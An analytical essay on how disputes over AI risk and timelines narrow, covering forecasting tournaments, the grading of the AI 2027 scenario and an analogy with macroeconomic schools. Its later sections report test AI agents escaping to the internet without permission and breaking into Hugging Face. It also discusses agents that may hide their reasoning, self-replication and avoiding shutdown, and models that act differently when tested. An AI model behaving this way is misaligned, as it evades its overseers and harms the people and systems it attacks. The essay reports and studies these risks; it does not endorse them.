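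The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4, not to the skeptics' arguments. The highest final estimate among the skeptics was 2 percent and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4 percent, so the two groups' estimates still did not overlap.

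Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, since each side could summarize most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first claim on that group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants and organizers then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. They collected about 250 ideas and turned 33 into questions that each person answered in about ten minutes. Four of the most promising became longer exercises. For each crux, participants estimated how likely a yes answer was and how large the risk would be if the answer was yes.

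Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much uncertainty a person should expect the answer to remove. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when a person is sure and 1 when *p* is one half. In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She gives a crux a 35 percent chance of a yes, which would raise her estimate to 28 percent, while a no would lower it to 15.7 percent. Her uncertainty is 0.722 now and will average 0.707 after she learns the answer, so the crux removes only about 2 percent of it. That was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

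The table shows median answers, in percent, for three cruxes that resolve by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not add up as one person's answers would.

| Crux | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25 | 25 / 22.8 | 1 | 1 / 0.1 |
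| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20 | 6 / 32.4 | 3 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30 | 28 / 16.7 | 5 | 1 / 0.02 |

The question in the first row was among the best cruxes for bringing the groups together. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and a yes would raise their median estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

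Part of the reason is arithmetic. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because that alone would put the present estimate above 0.1 percent. Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. Someone who gave catastrophe a 20 percent chance gave the world an 80 percent chance of avoiding it, while a skeptic who gave it 0.12 percent put the chance of avoiding it at 99.88 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the odds favoring the skeptic rise by a factor of only 1.25.

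Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether people they trusted changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, since such a change would suggest new information had appeared, but they could not rule out social pressure. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from whether American economic growth averaged more than 4 percent until 2030, or from whether AI could write academic articles and popular apps by itself, even though people argue about these questions constantly.

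The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction and a large fall in population or well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that disappeared after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

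This was one small project with people chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond to the same arguments. But beliefs often change little in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that a clear winner was rare. About 34 percent of the scholars reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

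### Scoring the 2022 tournament

The collaboration followed a larger competition, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

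By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 | 21.4 |
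| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. Multiplying their ratios therefore overstates the evidence for the experts, at about 65 to 1. If the results amount to a single surprise, the evidence favors the experts by only between 2 and 4 to 1.

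The experts did worse than the superforecasters where technology advanced more slowly than both groups expected. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also predicted far too much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts predicted nearly twice as much as the superforecasters. So the experts' better record on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast technical progress. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

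The institute also compared each forecaster's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill at short-run forecasting may still help in judging long-run risk, since the test could have missed a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. But the tournament doesn't support the claim that better forecasters believe in high risk, or that they believe in low risk.

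Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Economic forecasters often failed in the same way. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual ones. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups might be wrong, and that he wanted to make their starting points visible.

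Benchmark forecasts test views of AGI only if the two are connected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still think AGI is far away because benchmarks measure so little of what a job requires. Epoch calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the company Mechanize.

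### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen introduced it as highly uncertain. Lifland later said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had made the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

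In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. They divided actual progress by predicted progress in each category and combined the results. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, and they considered those less informative. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 become about 32. The rise to superintelligence would then begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. They moved this to mid-2028 through mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

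The average hides large differences. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, they had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 percent, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, so 85 percent may have been near the limit for a model that had not seen the answers.

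The project's score on coding time horizons depends on which of its forecasts is used. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons at an 80 percent success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in its published graph, which contained an error.

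After the scenario appeared, the evaluation group METR reported a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo then lowered their early 2025 estimate of research uplift, the speed that AI adds to AI research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of them said the low grade for uplift mainly reflected this revision, not slow improvement since.

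The 65 percent pace is weak evidence against the scenario writers' own views. When the scenario appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's was 2031. If progress is steady, these dates imply roughly 80 and 40 percent of the scenario's pace, and 65 percent falls between them. The writers also did the grading themselves, and judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on track. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's post objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" the way they would grade a test score.

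Some of the scenario's predictions for 2026 can already be checked. Its leading company reaches $55 billion in annual revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation that year. Citing one source, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic had passed the revenue figure by the end of July. No comparable AI developer was close to the valuation, since OpenAI was seeking about $1.4 trillion in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026).

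The prediction for time horizons will be harder to check. Progress at the scenario's pace would mean an 80 percent horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AI Futures Project's expected dates moved later during 2025, but in August its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates from a revised model.

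### Common ground, and its limits

*AI 2027* and Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the same month and seemed to contradict each other. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disputed six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk through control without solving alignment.

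At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides thought that AI would be a normal technology until it could do virtually everything people can, and that an AI this capable would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade. They thought such an AI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected AI to reach the limits of most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail at booking a flight in 2029.

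They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should report on their safety measures, that independent auditors should test AI systems, and that governments should hire people who understand them. Both sides considered a secret burst of rapid AI improvement dangerous.

The forecast about benchmarks has since come true, sooner than many people expected. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve, the best leading model scored under 1 percent at the test's release in March 2026. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 62.7 percent in September on the standard setup and 99.9 percent with features that OpenAI designed. Because both sides had said this could happen by 2027 or 2028, the result does not favor either side.

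Another shared forecast, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the manuscripts without such proofs could contain errors, and the two sides may not have had mathematics in mind. Still, rivals can agree and be wrong, as economists were before the 2008 crisis.

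### Which disputes narrowed

These exercises narrowed the dispute about the speed of technical progress more than any other dispute. The tournament counts against the slowest forecasts, and the grading of *AI 2027* counts against the fastest, at least through 2025. The statement by Kapoor and colleagues also narrowed the dispute about immediate safeguards, but only between two groups of writers. Andreessen, Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner did not take part in it, and none of its 11 points covers whether governments should slow frontier development. Eight months later, the AI Futures Project proposed a delay until 2040.

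The two groups still disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. The *AI 2027* group expects rapid improvement to follow. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the need for real-world data and experience to slow it, and think that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Automated research is therefore the most promising place to look for a test. When the two groups published their joint statement, they were still working on measurements that could provide one.

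No exercise came close to settling the probability of catastrophe, and none tested whether a delay, a national lead or open models would reduce it. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

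## What the macroeconomic record predicts for AI strategy

If schools of AI strategy behave like macroeconomic ones, new evidence will narrow some of their disputes and barely affect others. The table gives five predictions, each with the economic history behind it and an observation that would count against it. The predictions are inferences from that history, not findings from published research. Each has a deadline, because otherwise anyone defending it could always say it needs more time.

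| Prediction | Basis in macroeconomics | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A school that misses a date will change its parameters before its core beliefs | Monetarists switched from M1 to M2 and kept their theory | Within a year of a school's first missed date, most of its leading members give up its core claim |
| Schools will agree about measured capabilities sooner than about policy | Most economists accept that monetary policy affects output but still disagree about fiscal stimulus | By 2030, rival schools support much the same policies but still disagree about what AI systems can do |
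| A dramatic event will shift influence quickly and leave its cause in dispute | Keynesians lost influence in the 1970s while economists argued over oil, money and expectations | A year after such an event, influence has not moved, or the schools agree on the cause |
| Schools useful to governments, developers or funders will outlast equally accurate ones | Central banks needed models that gave monetary policy a job | By 2036, schools without such backers have kept as many full-time researchers as equally accurate schools with them |
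| Schools will merge around shared methods more often than one will win outright | Real-business-cycle and New Keynesian economists adopted a common type of model in the 1990s | By 2036, outright victories outnumber mergers |

### When a forecast date passes

The AI Futures Project has already moved its dates both earlier and later while keeping its claim that automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence. That fits the prediction about missed dates but doesn't test it, because the revisions came before the prediction.

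When AGI doesn't arrive by the date a school predicted, it is often reasonable for supporters to revise the date before the school's core claim. Suppose a supporter is 90 percent sure of the core claim and 50 percent sure of a separate assumption about timing. If both are true, AGI will arrive by the predicted date; otherwise, there is a 10 percent chance that it will. If the date passes without AGI, then by Bayes's rule the supporter's confidence in the timing assumption should fall from 50 to 9 percent, but confidence in the core claim should fall only from 90 to 82 percent.

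Repeated misses should lower confidence more than a single miss does. If the supporter picks a new date each time, with a new timing assumption that is again 50 percent likely, every miss halves the odds that the core claim is true. Four misses reduce the probability from 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) to 36 percent. A school that is as confident after four misses as it was at the start is not letting the evidence count against its core claim. The same is true of skeptics whose predictions about what AI will not do by a certain year keep failing.

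Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a date of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet. If no swarm has done so by the end of September 2027, he could say that the ability existed but safeguards held, or that it will take another year, so the date will be a useful test only if someone measures what the agents can do.

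### Agreement on capabilities and on policy

Rival schools of AI strategy should agree on test scores sooner than on the effects of policies, because test scores are easier to observe. One way to check this is to ask the same members of each school every year to forecast a set of test scores and rate a set of policies. The prediction would hold if, for example, the gap between the schools shrank by half on the forecasts and by a tenth on the policy ratings.

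The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* gives a rough idea of what such a survey might find. In it, more than a thousand employees of the companies building the most capable AI systems warned that AI research might soon be automated and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks or agreeing on when to act.

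The signatories disagreed about policy in their comments, which are reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. But employees who rejected the letter's view of the technology presumably didn't sign it, so the letter overstates how much agreement there is on that view.

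Some policy agreement has also come quickly. Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the idea within days. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, opposed limits negotiated by the leading AI companies but supported independent evaluation. These agreements should count against the prediction. Narrowing it to cover only policies that restrict development would be the kind of repair the macroeconomic schools made after a failed forecast.

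### How opinion moved after the agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other developers, including Anthropic, had less serious incidents. By August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was comparing the industry to a motor race under a caution flag. No company had formally agreed to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet the most capable models before they were widely released. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test such models.

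Amodei then called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from models that weak. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted evaluators inside companies first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

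Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward." So within about two months of the attack, the heads of four competing developers had publicly supported a more cautious pace.

The attack was only part of the reason. Amodei was also concerned that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the employees raised that concern in their letter without mentioning the attack. Since both happened in the same summer, nobody can say how far opinion would have moved without the attack. Economists had the same difficulty separating the effects of oil prices and money growth in the 1970s.

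Opinion outside these companies changed less. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a slowdown and that President Donald Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax." The investment analyst Gene Munster expected competition to limit any slowdown to something like a drop from 200 to 195 miles an hour. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

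The US government has taken some action, however. Several leading companies signed an agreement with Trump to police themselves, and the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Congress may go further. *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026) notes that the question could come to a head in the next Congress, which Democrats will lead. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any law would have to survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. Londono, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes that constraint.

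On November 30, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

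*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks a slowdown is not enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) says AI companies have let in the promised outside evaluators but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property.

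Behavior has changed less than public argument. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. If that is right, even stopping all development for six weeks would leave a year's progress about 77 percent above the previous year's, since 2 × 46/52 is 1.77. Anthropic delayed only the training of one model, which probably slowed its progress less than a full stop would have.

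Amodei has not changed schools either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "Our theory of change remains the same today" and still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He still believes that a careful company near the front can raise standards across the industry, but he now thinks the industry should move more slowly. Keynesians did something similar when they added expected inflation to the Phillips curve and went on recommending action against recessions. Advocates of halting AI development gained a larger audience and a bill in Congress in 2026, but they did not convert the heads of the leading companies.

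### Why the cause is still in dispute

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from the school that compares AI to electricity, describes two explanations of the attack on Hugging Face. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, which they expect to become harder to correct as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Cybersecurity specialists mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Each group could therefore fit the attack into what it already believed. The essay accepts parts of both explanations, arguing that known methods would have prevented the attack but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

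Commentators also disagreed about how to describe the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account in which the agents built civilizations and sacrificed themselves for one another. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that such language distracts from the failures of OpenAI, which had seen warning signs months earlier. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, passed on similar criticism from the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, though Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things.

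The matter remains unsettled. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued in late October that later reporting showed agents that OpenAI had failed to restrict properly, not the dangerous hackers described in early accounts. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that the independent investigators lacked records of some of the activity and used other AI agents to help them read the rest.

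Better records alone might not end the argument, because a break-in requires both agents that attempt it and barriers that fail. Suppose the agents in a test have a 20 percent chance of attempting a break-in, and the barriers have a 50 percent chance of failing if they do. The chance of a break-in is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Halving either number, the first through better alignment or the second through better security, would reduce this to 5 percent. An honest investigator could therefore blame either the agents or the barriers, and the pandemic car shortage left the same room for disagreement.

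AI developers can at least measure the two numbers separately. They can run the same agents many times behind stronger barriers and count the attempts, and they can have security testers attack the original barriers. These tests could narrow the dispute within a year of the incident, although the schools would still disagree about how often more capable agents will try.

### Who benefits from a doctrine

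The belief that a careful developer should stay ahead suits AI companies, much as New Keynesian models suited central banks. It gives a company a reason both to worry about its product and to build it.

Critics noticed that Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race could also help Anthropic's business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he made it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, thought that spending billions on a race for the largest model might not be the best sales pitch. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the campaign a "ninja move" that could serve both safety and business. These suspicions may be justified, but an argument that helps a company can still be correct, and opponents of a slowdown have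 business interests too. Nvidia sells chips, and a slowdown might reduce demand for them. Clément Delangue, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero and defends open models, runs Hugging Face, which hosts them.

Investors' reactions to Amodei's essays are hard to interpret. Several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 percent in September after his first essay. In November, after his second, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. The rise was worth roughly $90 billion, based on the company value of around $1.3 trillion given in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But rumors of a major technical breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the preceding weekend and could also have moved the price, so the rise isn't clear evidence that investors had begun to reward caution.

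People without such backers are also still active. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company. But this doesn't show that they can sustain a research program for ten years. To find out, someone would have to score the forecasts of several groups now, match groups with similar scores but different funding, and count their full-time researchers in 2036. If the forecasts were scored after the groups received funding, the better-funded groups might be more accurate simply because they could afford more research.

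### What a merger might look like

The case for expecting mergers is the weakest of the five because it relies mostly on one compromise between two groups of economists in the 1990s. Strict monetarism, by contrast, lost its main policy proposal and most of its supporters, though its rivals kept some of its ideas. The four AI strategy positions form only six pairs, so even a count of all of them in 2036 will be a small sample.

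A merger could also leave the underlying quarrel intact. Suppose two schools agree that AI makes the automated part of AI research ten times faster and that the rest continues at its old speed. If the automated part used to take a share *q* of the time, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − *q* + *q*/10).

Research goes about 1.8 times as fast if *q* is 0.5 and about 6.9 times as fast if it is 0.95. Someone who thinks researchers will always have to wait for data from the outside world can choose the lower value, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion can choose the higher one. They would share a model and publish in the same journals, much as economists with very different views of recessions share the New Keynesian model.

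AI researchers could measure *q*, though, by recording how long each part of a project takes. If *q* kept rising, the person who chose 0.5 would have to revise the estimate or explain why the same could not happen to the remaining work.

### Where the analogy fails

Disputes about how current AI models behave should end sooner than most disputes about recessions did, because researchers can run the same model a thousand times and change one instruction. Economists can't rerun 1979 with a different Federal Reserve chairman. Amodei makes a related point when he calls current models an almost endless source of insight and compares research on the alignment of earlier models to studying human psychology in bacteria.

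Experiments on current AI systems face a problem like the Lucas critique, because a more capable successor to an agent that behaves well in today's tests may be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently. Laboratory experiments also can't show how China would respond to an American slowdown in AI development.

AI data also arrive much faster than economic data. A quarterly economic forecast takes 25 years to build up 100 results. AI developers can publish 100 test results in far less time, but, like the AI questions in the forecasting tournament, these are not independent. If *n* results have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

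*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent results. With 100 results and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3.3, and 1,000 results would add almost nothing. AI strategy also has no equivalent of the century of money and price data that Friedman and Schwartz could study.

The largest difference between macroeconomics and AI strategy is that recessions end and happen again, so economists who misjudged one could do better in the next, and governments could try another policy. If AI caused human extinction, no one would survive to learn from the mistake. Smaller accidents can show which safeguards fail, but they do not reveal the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. AI strategists therefore have a stronger reason than macroeconomists usually had to act before the evidence is conclusive. The risk of extinction also makes a decisive test of the most alarming claims undesirable as well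 as difficult.

Macroeconomics is also a single case, and an obvious one to pick because its disputes lasted. Suppose that of 100 scientific disputes, 80 end within ten years and 20 continue for decades. A historian who studies only one of the 20 can't tell how likely a new dispute is to last, and may misunderstand why that one did. If revered leaders dominated 15 of the 20 long disputes and 60 of the 80 short ones, they dominated 75 percent of each group, so their dominance wouldn't explain why some disputes lasted longer. Someone would have to compare macroeconomics with fields that settled their arguments quickly before concluding that loyalty or employers kept its schools alive.

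### Good researchers and good strategists

The speed of AI research may mislead people about strategy. Neel Nanda studies how AI models work internally, but audiences at his talks often also ask him about the future of AI. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, he says they take his answers too seriously. An experiment can soon show a researcher that an idea was wrong, but there may never be enough evidence to correct a mistaken view of the long-term future. A person can therefore be excellent at research and keep bad strategic opinions for years.

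Nanda adds that strategy requires knowledge that AI researchers are not selected for, such as how governments will behave and how much they will sacrifice for safety. He also thinks people's opinions often reflect those of the people they talk to most. He still counts a good research record as some evidence of good judgment, and advises people to learn several views well enough to argue for each.

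His case comes from experience, not measurement, but it fits the forecasting tournament, in which short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. It also describes conditions in which the deference Romer complained about could grow, since people who can't check a strategic claim may judge it by the reputation of whoever makes it. The employees' letter shows where to be careful about such deference. Its signatories work on AI every day, so their warning that automated research may be close deserves a lot of weight. But most of them have no comparable experience of international agreements, and a specialist in arms control might be a better guide to whether governments could make one work.
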